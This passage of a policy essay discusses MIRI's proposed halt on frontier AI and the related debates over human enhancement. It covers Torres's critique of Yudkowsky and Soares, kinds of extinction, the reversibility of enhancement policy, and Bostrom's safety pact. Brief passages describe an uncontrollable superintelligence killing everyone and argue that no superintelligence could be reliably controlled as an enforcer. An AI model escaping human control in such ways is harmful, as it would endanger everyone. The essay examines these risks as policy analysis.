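In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer to cooperate with anyone who wants to shut down frontier AI, including people who oppose enhancement. They would leave the argument over whether governments should forbid or subsidise enhancement until the immediate danger has passed. They put the halt first because they don't expect enhanced researchers to win a race against AI companies.

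Leaving these questions for later is good coalition politics, and it works for a treaty that governments can amend. It doesn't work for an enforcer that nobody can amend, because its initial instructions already settle the questions. A ban gives enhancement time to develop only if it permits enhancement, and a solution to alignment is useful only if somebody can later end the ban. If either condition is missing, the people who agreed to argue later will have nothing left to decide.

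Ending the ban would be hard even for officials with the authority to do it. MIRI says that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence, but concedes that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to proceed. Soares's proposal to pursue enhancement or emulation is partly meant to avoid this problem, because success is easier for officials to recognise and the risks are lower. That may be true of the enhancement itself, but if enhanced researchers then announced that they had solved alignment, officials would have to judge that claim, which would be harder than judging whether the enhancement had worked.

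Torres thinks the coalition hides a deeper disagreement. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Torres believes an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone. But Torres wants to ban superintelligence permanently, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to build it once it is safe and use it to create a future of posthuman minds. Truthdig quotes Yudkowsky as willing in principle to sacrifice all of humanity for superintelligences that cared about each other, if that were the only reliable way to get them, though he added that nobody faces this choice. Torres calls the underlying idea "digital eugenics", because it would replace the human species instead of improving it, and accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of concealing it from readers of their book.

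The charge of concealment is overstated. Yudkowsky says in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's companion website, that both authors "dream of wonderful transhumanist futures". *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, by If Anyone Builds It, adds that humanity should build superintelligence someday. Someone who read only the printed book could still miss this, if Torres describes the book accurately. Torres also makes Yudkowsky's views sound more settled than they are. Yudkowsky was musing when he talked about clearing humans off the Earth to leave it as a park, and in the same conversation he saw a case for letting people choose eternal youth without brain upgrades.

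Torres's distinction between two kinds of extinction is more useful to a drafter. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out, whether or not it leaves successors. In final extinction, it dies out and leaves none. The preamble of MIRI's draft is about preventing human extinction but doesn't say which kind. Suppose that over 500 years everybody chose to become an upload or had heavily edited children, until no ordinary humans were left. Torres would regard this as the disaster the ban should have prevented, while a transhumanist might call it a success. An enforcer interpreting the preamble would have to choose between these views.

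Torres also doubts that anyone could ever control a superintelligence, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a permanent safety guarantee for software that keeps rewriting itself to a perpetual motion machine. If they are right, no one could safely rely on a superintelligence to enforce a permanent ban, because that would require the same guarantee. Torres's position therefore implies that humans, or a much simpler machine, would have to enforce it.

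### How easily people could undo a mistake

In an ordinary country, a mistaken cap on enhancement is easier to correct than a mistaken decision to allow it. Nobody has had an irreversible treatment under the cap, so parliament can lift it and clinics can open soon afterwards. Lifting it can't recover the lost years or bring back anyone who died of a disease that enhanced researchers would have cured. If a country allows enhancement and later changes its mind, officials can stop the sale of implants and limit the AI that implants connect to. But people born with selected or edited genomes will keep them for life and pass half of their DNA to each child. They will also be able to vote against new restrictions, and will probably have good lawyers to challenge them.

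If a ban's enforcer can't be amended, people keep more choices when it permits enhancement than when it prohibits it. If the enforcer allows enhancement, each government can still restrict it at home, as Britain does with polygenic tests on embryos, and can change its mind later. If the enforcer caps ability, no government can permit what it forbids, even if every citizen wants it. People can get around national restrictions, as British patients do by sending their data to America, and a government that feared a rival might not dare to impose them. But national restrictions still seem better than a perfectly enforced cap, because voters can change them.

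Allowing enhancement could still lead to mistakes that nobody could correct. A network of linked minds might become a superintelligence, so the enforcer would still need its other tests. In Bostrom's outsourcers scenario, nobody would be left who wanted to go back.

Postponing the decision keeps both options open, but the temporary rule will influence the final decision. About 130 million children are born each year. If 1% of them came from selected embryos during a 20-year postponement, 26 million selected people would exist when the debate resumed, and a cap would then be a judgement on them. If a temporary cap prevented those births, there would be no such people to describe what the world had missed. A limit on radical enhancement alone would influence the later decision less than a limit on all enhancement, because few people could reach the radical level within 20 years even without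 a limit.

People may also fail to notice that they have made a mistake. Blackford argues that radical enhancement would change the values by which people later judged it. A society could become something its founders would have hated and be delighted with the result. Similarly, people who grew up under a cap might see nothing wrong with it. Blackford concludes that people have little choice but to decide by the values they hold now, and that this gives even those who welcome radical enhancement a reason to proceed in small steps.

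Bostrom suggests a precaution for individuals, which he calls a safety pact. Before modifying your mind in an important way, you would authorise people you trust to undo the change if they believed your earlier self would not have approved of the result. An upload could appoint an earlier copy of itself. The pact could work for an implant or a linked AI, as long as the manufacturer kept the old software, but a person selected as an embryo has no earlier self to restore.
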